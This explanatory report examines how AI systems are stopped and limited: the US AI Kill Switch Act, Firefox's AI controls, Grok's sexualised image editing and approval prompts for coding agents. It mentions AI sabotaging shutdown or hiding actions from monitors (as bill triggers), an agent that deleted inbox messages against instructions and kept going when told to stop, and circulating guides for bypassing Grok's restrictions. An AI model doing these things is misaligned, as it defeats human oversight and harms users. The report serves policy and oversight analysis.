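The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) attempts to write those rules. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident days earlier. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, and Feldgoise and colleagues listed it as a proposal on November 12.

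The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have the power to order a stop. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill targets very large companies. It covers a company only if the company operates the technology, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Developing the technology must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. Organisations that offer it only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The clinic is far too small to qualify, and the software company that sold it the assistant probably is too, so the duties would fall on the developer of the underlying model. The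 Secretary would update these definitions every year, weighing the burden on small businesses against the need to cover work that matters for national security.

In a news article on his office's website, Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill as written would not affect models that people can download and run themselves. He calls these models a difficult problem because the developer can't fix copies that other people already hold.

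#### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events would count, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
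- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second requires anyone to be harmed, and the fourth is very broad. One of its examples is a system that behaves contrary to instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context". Suppose the clinic tells its assistant to draft replies about medication but never to send them, and the assistant sends one. Read literally, the definition might make this a loss-of-control scenario. The model's developer would have 15 days after learning of it to file a report, and the Secretary would gain the power to act against a model that millions of other people use. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which ought to rule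 out a shutdown over one email, but much depends on how "proportionate" is interpreted.

In another respect the triggers are narrow, because an incident must have occurred and a credible warning is not enough. Some of the bill's supporters seem to have missed this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who praises the bill for empowering the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in describing the graded controls that the Secretary must consider requiring from companies. Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 episode, but a weakness that researchers find and report doesn't clearly match any of the four triggers.

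#### How far an order could go

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, companies would have to be able to carry out every measure on one list, and the Secretary must consider those on a second list when writing the detailed rules. The table combines both lists, roughly from mildest to most severe, and shows what each measure might mean for the clinic.

| Measure | Status in the bill | Possible effect at the clinic |
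|---|---|---|
| Slow the model down, or limit access or computing power | Secretary must consider it | Urgent messages take longer to reach the top of the queue |
| Disable or restrict one capability | Secretary must consider it | The assistant drafts replies but can't book |
| Move work to a backup or an earlier version | Secretary must consider it | The assistant runs on an older model |
| Suspend one account, user or pattern of use | Companies must be able to do it | None, unless the clinic's use fits the pattern |
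| Suspend the whole technology | Secretary must consider it | The assistant stops for the time being |
| End users' access, stop the model running or shut it down | Companies must be able to do it | The assistant stops, perhaps for good |

Throttling, or slowing a system down, is only on the second list, although Lieu's office says the bill would require companies to be able to do it. The backup and the earlier version, which would do most to keep the clinic working, are also on that list. The graduated response that supporters praise therefore depends largely on rules the department has yet to write, though it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing them.

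The power to suspend individual accounts is surprisingly broad. Companies would have to be able to cut off any user whom they or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the company's terms of service. An order could be issued only after an incident, but a bill about catastrophes shouldn't need to mention terms of service. The bill also provides no appeal for users who lose access this way.

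#### Penalties and review

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

A company that disobeys an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The smallest company under the bill averages about $1.4 million a day in AI revenue, so a $20 million fine would be ruinous. A company with AI revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine and keep running. The Attorney General could also sue a company. Small violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery.

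The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill does not specify how an order ends. Stock exchanges set the length of a trading halt before it begins, but under this bill a company that had fixed its model would have to wait for the Secretary to lift the order or for a court to overturn it. A simple improvement would be for each order to expire on a set date unless a fresh decision renews it. This would also guard against the official in the earlier example, who has far more reason to stop a system than to let it restart.

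Only the company can appeal the order. The clinic might get a notice, and its patients would probably hear about the order from its staff. They would also find it hard to judge the order because, under the bill, non-public information that companies submit is exempt from freedom of information laws.

### The case for the bill and the case against

Supporters of a shutdown requirement argue that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down, as Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI says in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As Lieu's office describes it, the poll concerned whether companies should have a switch, so it is weaker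 evidence about whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should be able to order its use.

The best-known analogy from the bill's supporters compares AI controls to car brakes. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, who argues that developers with reliable controls will ship faster and win customers. That seems right when the developer operates the controls, but the bill also gives the government a way to stop a system. A hospital choosing a model might find this reassuring or alarming, depending on how far it trusts the government of the day.

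Rozenshtein's criticism of the existing powers gives the bill's supporters a better argument. The government has already shown that it can stop a model, so rejecting the bill would leave it with a power that has no clear standard. Supporters can say that even a flawed set of triggers, a duty to act proportionately and a way to go to court would be an improvement. This argument is weaker because the bill doesn't repeal or limit the use of export controls, so an administration that found the bill's triggers inconvenient could presumably go back to those controls.

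Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what the order would shut off, and when it would be justified. The bill answers the first question by naming the Secretary. On the second, its options range from a single account to an entire model, and its only guidance is that the choice be proportionate. Klaassen and Frazier's concern is strongest on the third, because the loss-of-control trigger could cover anything from a catastrophe to an email assistant that ignores an instruction.

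In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its controllers out of its servers, then dismiss the scenario as science fiction that "makes for bad policy". The scenario still raises a practical problem for the bill, which works by sending orders to a company. If the company's staff were locked out of their own servers, they would already be trying to regain control, and an order would add nothing.

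Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut a system's electricity as a fallback. They concentrate on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify, where a power cut would be most useful. Even then, if the company won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop the system either, since in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism partly applies to the House bill, which requires companies to maintain the means of stopping a system and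 provides for compliance checks after an order, but doesn't explicitly require those means to be tested beforehand.

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to the switch metaphor. Baker told Hall that AI depends on such a complex web of connected technologies that boiling the problem down to a single switch is "reductive". The objection applies better to the bill's name than to its contents, which include half a dozen measures short of a full shutdown. But the name matters, because if the public expects one button, an official who slows a model down or restricts one capability may seem to have failed to press it. Baker and Kahana both see better monitoring as a key to catching incidents early, when a smaller step might be enough.

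### Other proposals in America and Britain

Congress has at least two other proposals before it. Feldgoise and colleagues point to S. 5417 in the Senate and Representative Kean's kill switch legislation in the House. Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to be capable of a shutdown and would let officials order one. Feldgoise and colleagues note that only some of the current proposals would do both.

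California is at an earlier stage. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, included a kill switch requirement. The AI bills Newsom signed in September 2026 contain no such requirement, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order doesn't create one either. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026) describes the kill switch as a proposal for the state to consider.

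Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists two proposals under consideration. One would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models. The other would place independent third parties inside those companies to verify their safety frameworks and assess their safety tests.

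The announcement doesn't mention any power for the state to order a shutdown. Such a requirement could leave the decision with the company, an arrangement Vermeer distrusts. The independent reviewers might partly compensate for this, because people with no stake in the product would see the evidence while there was still time to act. They could also check whether the shutoff works. Goldman says the order addresses "whether a model can be reliably shut down", a question officials should want answered well before an emergency.

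New York Governor Kathy Hochul said on September 21 that the state could next consider AI kill switches, according to Clark (2026) in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The reason given in the headline is that the country would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

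This argument is reasonable when applied to a country halting its own AI development while others continue, but less persuasive against an off switch for a particular system that has gone wrong. If an AI model were cancelling hospital appointments across England, ministers would want to be able to stop it there, wherever its developer was based, and British hospitals and network operators could do so on their own systems. Without its own arrangement, Britain would depend on the developer or the US government to act. It would also have little say if Washington stopped a model that was working well in British clinics.

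## Switching off or limiting single features

If English hospitals blocked a model that was cancelling appointments, they would also lose whatever it did well. The clinic's receptionist wants to turn off the urgency sorting but keep the drafts. That requires a feature-level control, which is a setting or restriction that turns off or limits one function and leaves the rest running.

She can have one only if the software company built the assistant so that the sorting can be separated from everything else. Suppose the assistant uses its urgency ratings both to order the inbox and to choose which appointments to offer. If a setting only hid the ratings from her screen, they would still affect who gets seen on Monday. To turn the function off properly, the company has to find everything that uses its output.

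When the sorting feature is off, the messages have to be ordered some other way. The inbox could go back to order of arrival, or the receptionist could rank the messages herself, as she did before the clinic bought the assistant. If the clinic has since cut her hours because the software does the sorting, she won't have enough time to work with the feature off.

The product also has to keep the user's settings. One person quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, turned off data collection and ad tracking in their main apps but found that the settings reverted "after every major update". This person now keeps a dated record of changed settings to check after updates. This is a single complaint, but users can easily miss this kind of failure.

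Finally, the company needs a rule for whether new features start on or off. For example, it might later add a tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The receptionist's existing setting wouldn't cover that tool, because it applies only to urgency sorting.

### The AI mode switcher

*AI Mode Switcher*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a general design for this kind of control. It is part of CSIRO's catalogue of patterns, which are reusable solutions to common software problems.

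Engineers usually decide where a system will use AI when they design it. A mode switcher leaves that decision to the user or operator, who can turn the AI component on or off while the system is running. CSIRO describes several other parts that can go with the switch. A built-in guard lets the AI component run only under conditions the designers set in advance, so the clinic's sorting might work only in languages the company has tested. In critical situations, a human expert can approve or override a decision before it takes effect. A fallback mechanism can undo a decision by returning the system to its earlier state, and a recourse channel lets people ask questions or report a bad result.

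CSIRO lists two drawbacks. The first is that performance depends heavily on the quality of the system's non-AI parts. The receptionist faces this problem if nobody has time to sort messages by hand.

The second concerns systems that work in real time or close to it, which might perform worse if somebody keeps switching the AI on and off. CSIRO doesn't explain why, but handovers are a likely reason. At 100 kilometres an hour a car travels about 28 metres every second, and a driver who has just taken over needs a moment to work out what is going on. Repeated switching could cause problems even at the clinic. If the receptionist turned the sorting off at ten, on at eleven and off again at noon, part of the queue would be in order of urgency and part in order of arrival. She might then assume that the assistant had checked a message it had never rated. It would probably be safer to let her change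 the setting only at the start of a shift.

CSIRO gives three examples of the pattern in use, all of them vehicles: Teslas with Autopilot, Waymo cars with safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus whose attendant can take over by braking. The warning is about systems of this kind.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compiled the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* from 205 academic sources and 69 from companies, governments and other organisations. It is better evidence that people use or recommend a design than that the design works. CSIRO says that a mode switcher increases trust and supports autonomy, which is plausible, but a review of existing designs can't test it.

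### Firefox's AI controls

The web browser Firefox has an unusually complete set of controls for individual features, which came out of a backlash that Enzor-DeMeo (2026) recalls in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*. As incoming chief executive of Mozilla, Firefox's maker, Enzor-DeMeo had talked in interviews about bringing AI into the browser. One of the new chief executive's first decisions was to build a switch that turned the AI features off.

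Firefox 148, which began rolling out on February 24, 2026, added a panel of AI controls to the desktop browser's settings. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, the panel covers five features: page translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, key points from a link before the user opens it, and a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude.

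A single switch, "Block AI enhancements", hides all of these and any pop-ups promoting them. Each feature also has its own menu, with three settings that Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines:

- "Available" means that the user can see the feature and use it.
- "Enabled" means that the user has opted in to the feature.
- "Blocked" means that the user can neither see nor use it. Firefox also removes any AI model it had downloaded to the user's computer for that feature.

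The switch allows exceptions. Someone who reads a lot of Portuguese websites can block everything and then set translation back to "Available". Firefox will still block any AI feature that Mozilla adds later, as long as the switch stays on. Mozilla says users' choices stay in place across updates.

The rule for later features applies only to people who use the switch. If one user turned it on and another set all five features to "Blocked" by hand, their browsers would look the same until Mozilla added a sixth feature, which only the second user would see. This matters because newer features may be more intrusive. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, from September 2026, describes a test version of Smart Window, an assistant that can work with a person's open tabs and browsing history if they permit it.

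Deciding what counts as AI is harder. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* doesn't count traditional machine learning, such as systems that rank or personalise things, because browsers have used it for a while. Firefox's AI off switch stops browser extensions from using Firefox's own AI, but they can still use outside AI services. The switch also doesn't control websites or search engines, so a user who has blocked AI may still see an AI-written answer at the top of a search page.

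Mozilla doesn't seem to have settled whether translation counts as generative AI, the kind that produces new content. Its support page says that Firefox translates with generative AI, but its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, calls translation machine learning and contrasts it with features that feel closer to generative AI. When the company's own descriptions differ, users can hardly be expected to know which features a switch for "AI" will turn off.

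Enzor-DeMeo writes that "almost nobody used" the switch. In the months after its release, about 1 percent of users turned AI off completely and 3 percent turned off specific features. Enzor-DeMeo doesn't conclude that people love AI, and cites a Pew survey in which 59 percent of US adults weren't confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

Some users may have liked the features, while others may have ignored them or never opened the settings. Mozilla's figures don't distinguish between these groups. The switch may still be useful to people who never touch it, since they can change their minds later.

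### Defaults and weaker controls

If the 1 percent and the 3 percent don't overlap, about 96 percent of Firefox users left every AI setting alone. Firefox's switch for blocking AI features is off by default, so these people will see new ones as Mozilla introduces them.

*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that AI assistants should be off by default in messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. An assistant that sends messages elsewhere for processing can weaken this protection. If it stays off until users ask for it, people who do nothing keep their encryption intact. The argument is strong for features that expose private data, but weaker for a feature that runs entirely on the user's own computer, where the main drawback of leaving it on may be some clutter.

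The paper also recommends giving users a separate way to opt out of each feature, making it as easy to find as the way to opt in, and stating clearly what will still work afterwards. It suggests separating consent to use an AI feature from consent to let the company train its models on that use. The clinic's receptionist, for example, might be happy to accept drafted replies but object to the software company learning from her patients' messages.

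Wording can also make a control harder to use. To turn off Firefox's AI features, a user has to turn on "Block AI enhancements", which is easy to misread in a hurry. The word "enhancements" also implies that the features are improvements, though some people open the panel because they disagree.

Other products offer less control. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how software companies push AI features on their users, found that the exercise app Strava had added AI comments to people's activities with no way to turn them off. The comments should have been easy to make optional, since recording a run doesn't depend on them. Google Play, Google's app store, let users turn off an AI feature, but not permanently. Notion, a program for notes and databases, included an AI summary field in a database by default, and users who didn't want it had to delete it. These companies may have changed their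 products since 2025.

### Whether settings give real control

A Firefox user can see that the switch has had an effect, because the blocked features disappear. Settings for a social media feed are harder to check. If someone asks for fewer posts about dieting and sees fewer the next day, the setting may have worked, or people may have posted less about dieting.

*The illusion of control* (2018), by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that such settings can act as placebos. Participants were more satisfied with an experimental feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often held themselves responsible, even if the control behaved randomly. On real social media, using the existing settings made little difference to satisfaction, and people often used their own methods, such as scrolling quickly past unwanted posts.

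A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, gave 762 American adults a minute to browse a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had a fake slider that shuffled them. The rest had either a button that swapped the first two threads or no control. In the 2018 study, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In the 2025 study, the largest average difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

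About three in ten people with a slider used it, and the slight gain in satisfaction appeared only among those who did. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may not have been purely a placebo effect. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider gave people more posts to read.

The smaller effect suggests that companies can't make users much happier with fake controls, which is fairly good news. But people who used the fake slider felt about as much in control as those who used the real one, so feeling in control is a poor test of whether a setting works.

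In an experiment that *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) revisits, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly. People often avoid algorithms, even ones that outperform human forecasters, and researchers think that a desire for personal control is one reason. Letting people make small adjustments is helpful when the algorithm is good, but it also gives companies a reason to offer a token adjustment, since people may accept the system without gaining much influence over it.

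Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons in a randomised experiment, using data from 22,722 volunteers. The study counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the person had already rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent.

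TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that YouTube said the researchers had misunderstood the tools, which apply to a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic. This is a reasonable criticism of how the study counted failures, but it doesn't help users much. One participant removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough and what happened to her bones, presumably wanting to avoid similar videos too. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of others about people who had swallowed silica gel, glow sticks or a lava lamp.

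"Not interested" works better on TikTok, at least at first. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied the viewing histories of software-controlled TikTok accounts to new accounts, so they could test different behaviours on accounts with the same past. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was close to the share in an unpersonalised feed. But TikTok puts this option in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may not find it.

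The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. For accounts that had previously only skipped the topic, it returned in all five trials for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested", but it still returned for some.

Firefox keeps a feature blocked until the user changes the setting, whereas TikTok treats "Not Interested" as one signal among many, which later behaviour can outweigh. People who start watching again have sometimes changed their minds, but someone trying to give up gambling might watch a few betting videos late one night and be dismayed to find more of them in the morning. A setting that lasts through a lapse would be far more useful to a person with a habit to break.

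### Three responses to Grok's image editing

A user's own settings can't protect other people from that user. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could give its built-in chatbot, Grok, a photograph of a real person and ask for a sexualised version. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. The people in the photographs had no setting to change, so they depended on governments, regulators and Grok's developer, xAI, for protection.

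In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely, but restored access within weeks. A national block can take effect without the company's cooperation, but it also stops people from using the chatbot for unrelated tasks such as writing cover letters. It does not fully protect the country's residents either, because people abroad can still use Grok to alter their photographs.

A developer can instead limit one function for everyone. Lu and colleagues cite Google, which restricted facial recognition in its image-analysis service to a few celebrities. Anthropic's later classifier for Fable 5 was even narrower because it blocked individual requests. In January, xAI announced technical restrictions on Grok's image generation. In principle, this was the best-targeted response because it addressed the harmful function without affecting the rest of the chatbot.

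The restrictions didn't solve the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a June investigation by *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Limits on making new images also don't remove existing ones. Staff have to find those and take them down, and Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

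xAI has also gone after a user. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. Meanwhile, the company faced lawsuits arguing that it was responsible for what Grok produced. Both could be at fault. A user chooses what to request, but only the company can remove the function for everyone.

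On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One question is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying them, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The law requires such a report when a new function would have a critical impact on a platform's risks.

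Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok even if X considers it a separate service, because it is either part of X or a related system. This seems right, since people were making and sharing the images on X. If a platform could leave integrated features out of its reports, it could avoid examining the ones most likely to cause trouble.

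The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on December 3, 2026. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, and ten months without a decision is a good reason to worry about enforcement. But one practical advantage of the ban is that it prohibits a particular function, so regulators shouldn't have to settle whether Grok belongs in X's risk reports before they can act.

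## Approving, interrupting and overriding single actions

A ban suits "nudification" because the function does harm almost whenever someone uses it. Moving a clinic appointment usually helps and only occasionally does serious harm, so the clinic would want to keep the function and catch the bad cases. The finest-grained safeguards let a person decide on one action, or one decision, at a time. People can step in at four points:

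- Approval comes before the action. The assistant proposes to move a patient's blood test, and nothing happens until the receptionist agrees.
- Interruption comes during it. The receptionist notices that the assistant is rearranging the wrong Monday and stops it halfway.
- Undoing comes afterwards. She moves the blood test back, or overrides the assistant's urgency rating with her own.
- Appeal also comes afterwards, but it belongs to the affected person. The patient objects to the new date, and somebody with the power to change it looks again.

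Approval works only if the receptionist reads the request, and interruption works only if she is watching. An action can be undone only if it is reversible and somebody notices the mistake in time. To appeal against a decision, a patient has to know about it.

### When an agent should ask

An agent needs to ask before some actions but not all of them, because asking every time wastes much of the time it could save, and never asking will eventually lead it to do something awful. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut, a Microsoft Research program, handled an early version of this problem. LookOut read each email that its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it waited, asked, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. Horvitz compared the expected value of acting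 with that of not acting to find the probability above which acting was better. The design also accounted for the annoyance of needless interruptions.

A simplified version of this reasoning gives a rule for approval prompts. Let p be the chance that an action is right, B the benefit if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the burden of asking. Suppose for now that the reviewer can always tell whether an action is right, and that a blocked action brings neither benefit nor loss.

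- Acting at once is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average.
- Asking first is worth pB − c, because the reviewer allows the right actions and blocks the wrong ones.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.

The term pB appears in both of the first two lines, so it cancels out. Acting beats asking when

(1 − p)L < c

The left side is the average loss that a prompt would prevent, and the right side is the loss the prompt itself causes. The action's benefit doesn't affect the comparison because a good action goes ahead either way. If c is 0.1, an action with L = 2 needs p above 0.95 before the agent should skip the prompt, and one with L = 99 needs p above about 0.999. At the clinic, the first action might be sending a reminder to a patient who has already cancelled, and the second might be cancelling an urgent scan.

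Real reviewers miss things. If the receptionist misses a share m of the bad actions, asking is worth only pB − (1 − p)mL − c, and acting beats asking when

(1 − p)(1 − m)L < c

If she approves everything, m is 1 and the left side is zero, so the prompt takes time without preventing any bad actions. The table shows what the agent should do at different values of p, with B = 1 and c = 0.1. It compares a perfect reviewer with one who misses 86 percent of bad actions, roughly the rate in an experiment described below.

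| Loss if wrong | Share missed | Do nothing | Ask | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | p below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 2 | 86% | p below 0.67 | Never | Above 0.67 |
| 99 | None | p below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| 99 | 86% | p below 0.990 | 0.990 to 0.993 | Above 0.993 |

Asking for approval is almost never the best choice when the reviewer is inattentive. An agent that is 95 percent sure it should cancel a scan should ask a careful receptionist, but if the receptionist approves every request, the agent would do better to leave the scan alone. Organisations often respond to a risky action by adding an approval prompt, when they may need to prevent the agent from taking the action.

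The formula treats c as fixed, although each prompt may also make people read the next one less carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly for a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional request, down to a floor of 20 percent. The requests came from a set of 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer tired after 25 requests, sending every action for approval let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions let 42 percent through. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and that nobody has yet fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers.

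Designers can also reduce L. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the most relevant week and left the rest to them. The clinic's assistant could draft a message without sending it, or hold each outgoing message for ten minutes. If the receptionist can easily reverse an action, the loss is only the trouble of reversing it plus any harm done before she notices, so a prompt is rarely worth the interruption. But she can't reverse a message telling a patient that her scan is cancelled once the patient has read it.

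A stop control has to work even when the agent ignores instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a case in which an agent deleted messages from its user's inbox despite an instruction to confirm first, and continued when she told it to stop. The control should therefore block actions in the software that carries them out, rather than just send the agent another message.

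### What people do with approval prompts

Most of the evidence is about programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer, often asking permission first. Much of the data comes from companies measuring their own products.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops.

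Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, rather than abandoning oversight. That may be right, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Claude itself sorted these reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more of their input.

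The company also argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily improving safety. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the formula above supports it for low-stakes actions. Its data mostly covers programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. Checking a reply about a patient's medication may take as much expertise as writing it.

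In August 2026 Anthropic replaced permission prompts in Claude Code with an automatic reviewer, called auto mode, as the default for most individual and small-team users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts. A rate this high is often a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see frequent prompts start approving them without reading. But a careful reader would also approve 97 prompts out of 100 if 97 were harmless.

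Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them, a more informative figure. The agent presents each plan once, before starting work, in language people can follow. Users surely rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but the rejections show that people will object when they have something worth reading.

To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

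The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a programmer would probably catch more than 13.6 percent while an agent was working on her employer's customer database. The decline is harder to attribute to low stakes, because they were equally low throughout, but people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent under auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

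#### Surveys by outside researchers

Academic surveys suggest the same, though they rely on programmers' self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

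Programmers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem much less likely than others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because an action can do damage that never shows up in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password.

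Programmers who knew the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings will cure approval fatigue.

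The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even an alert and careful reviewer can't judge from the script's name.

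### Letting software review the actions

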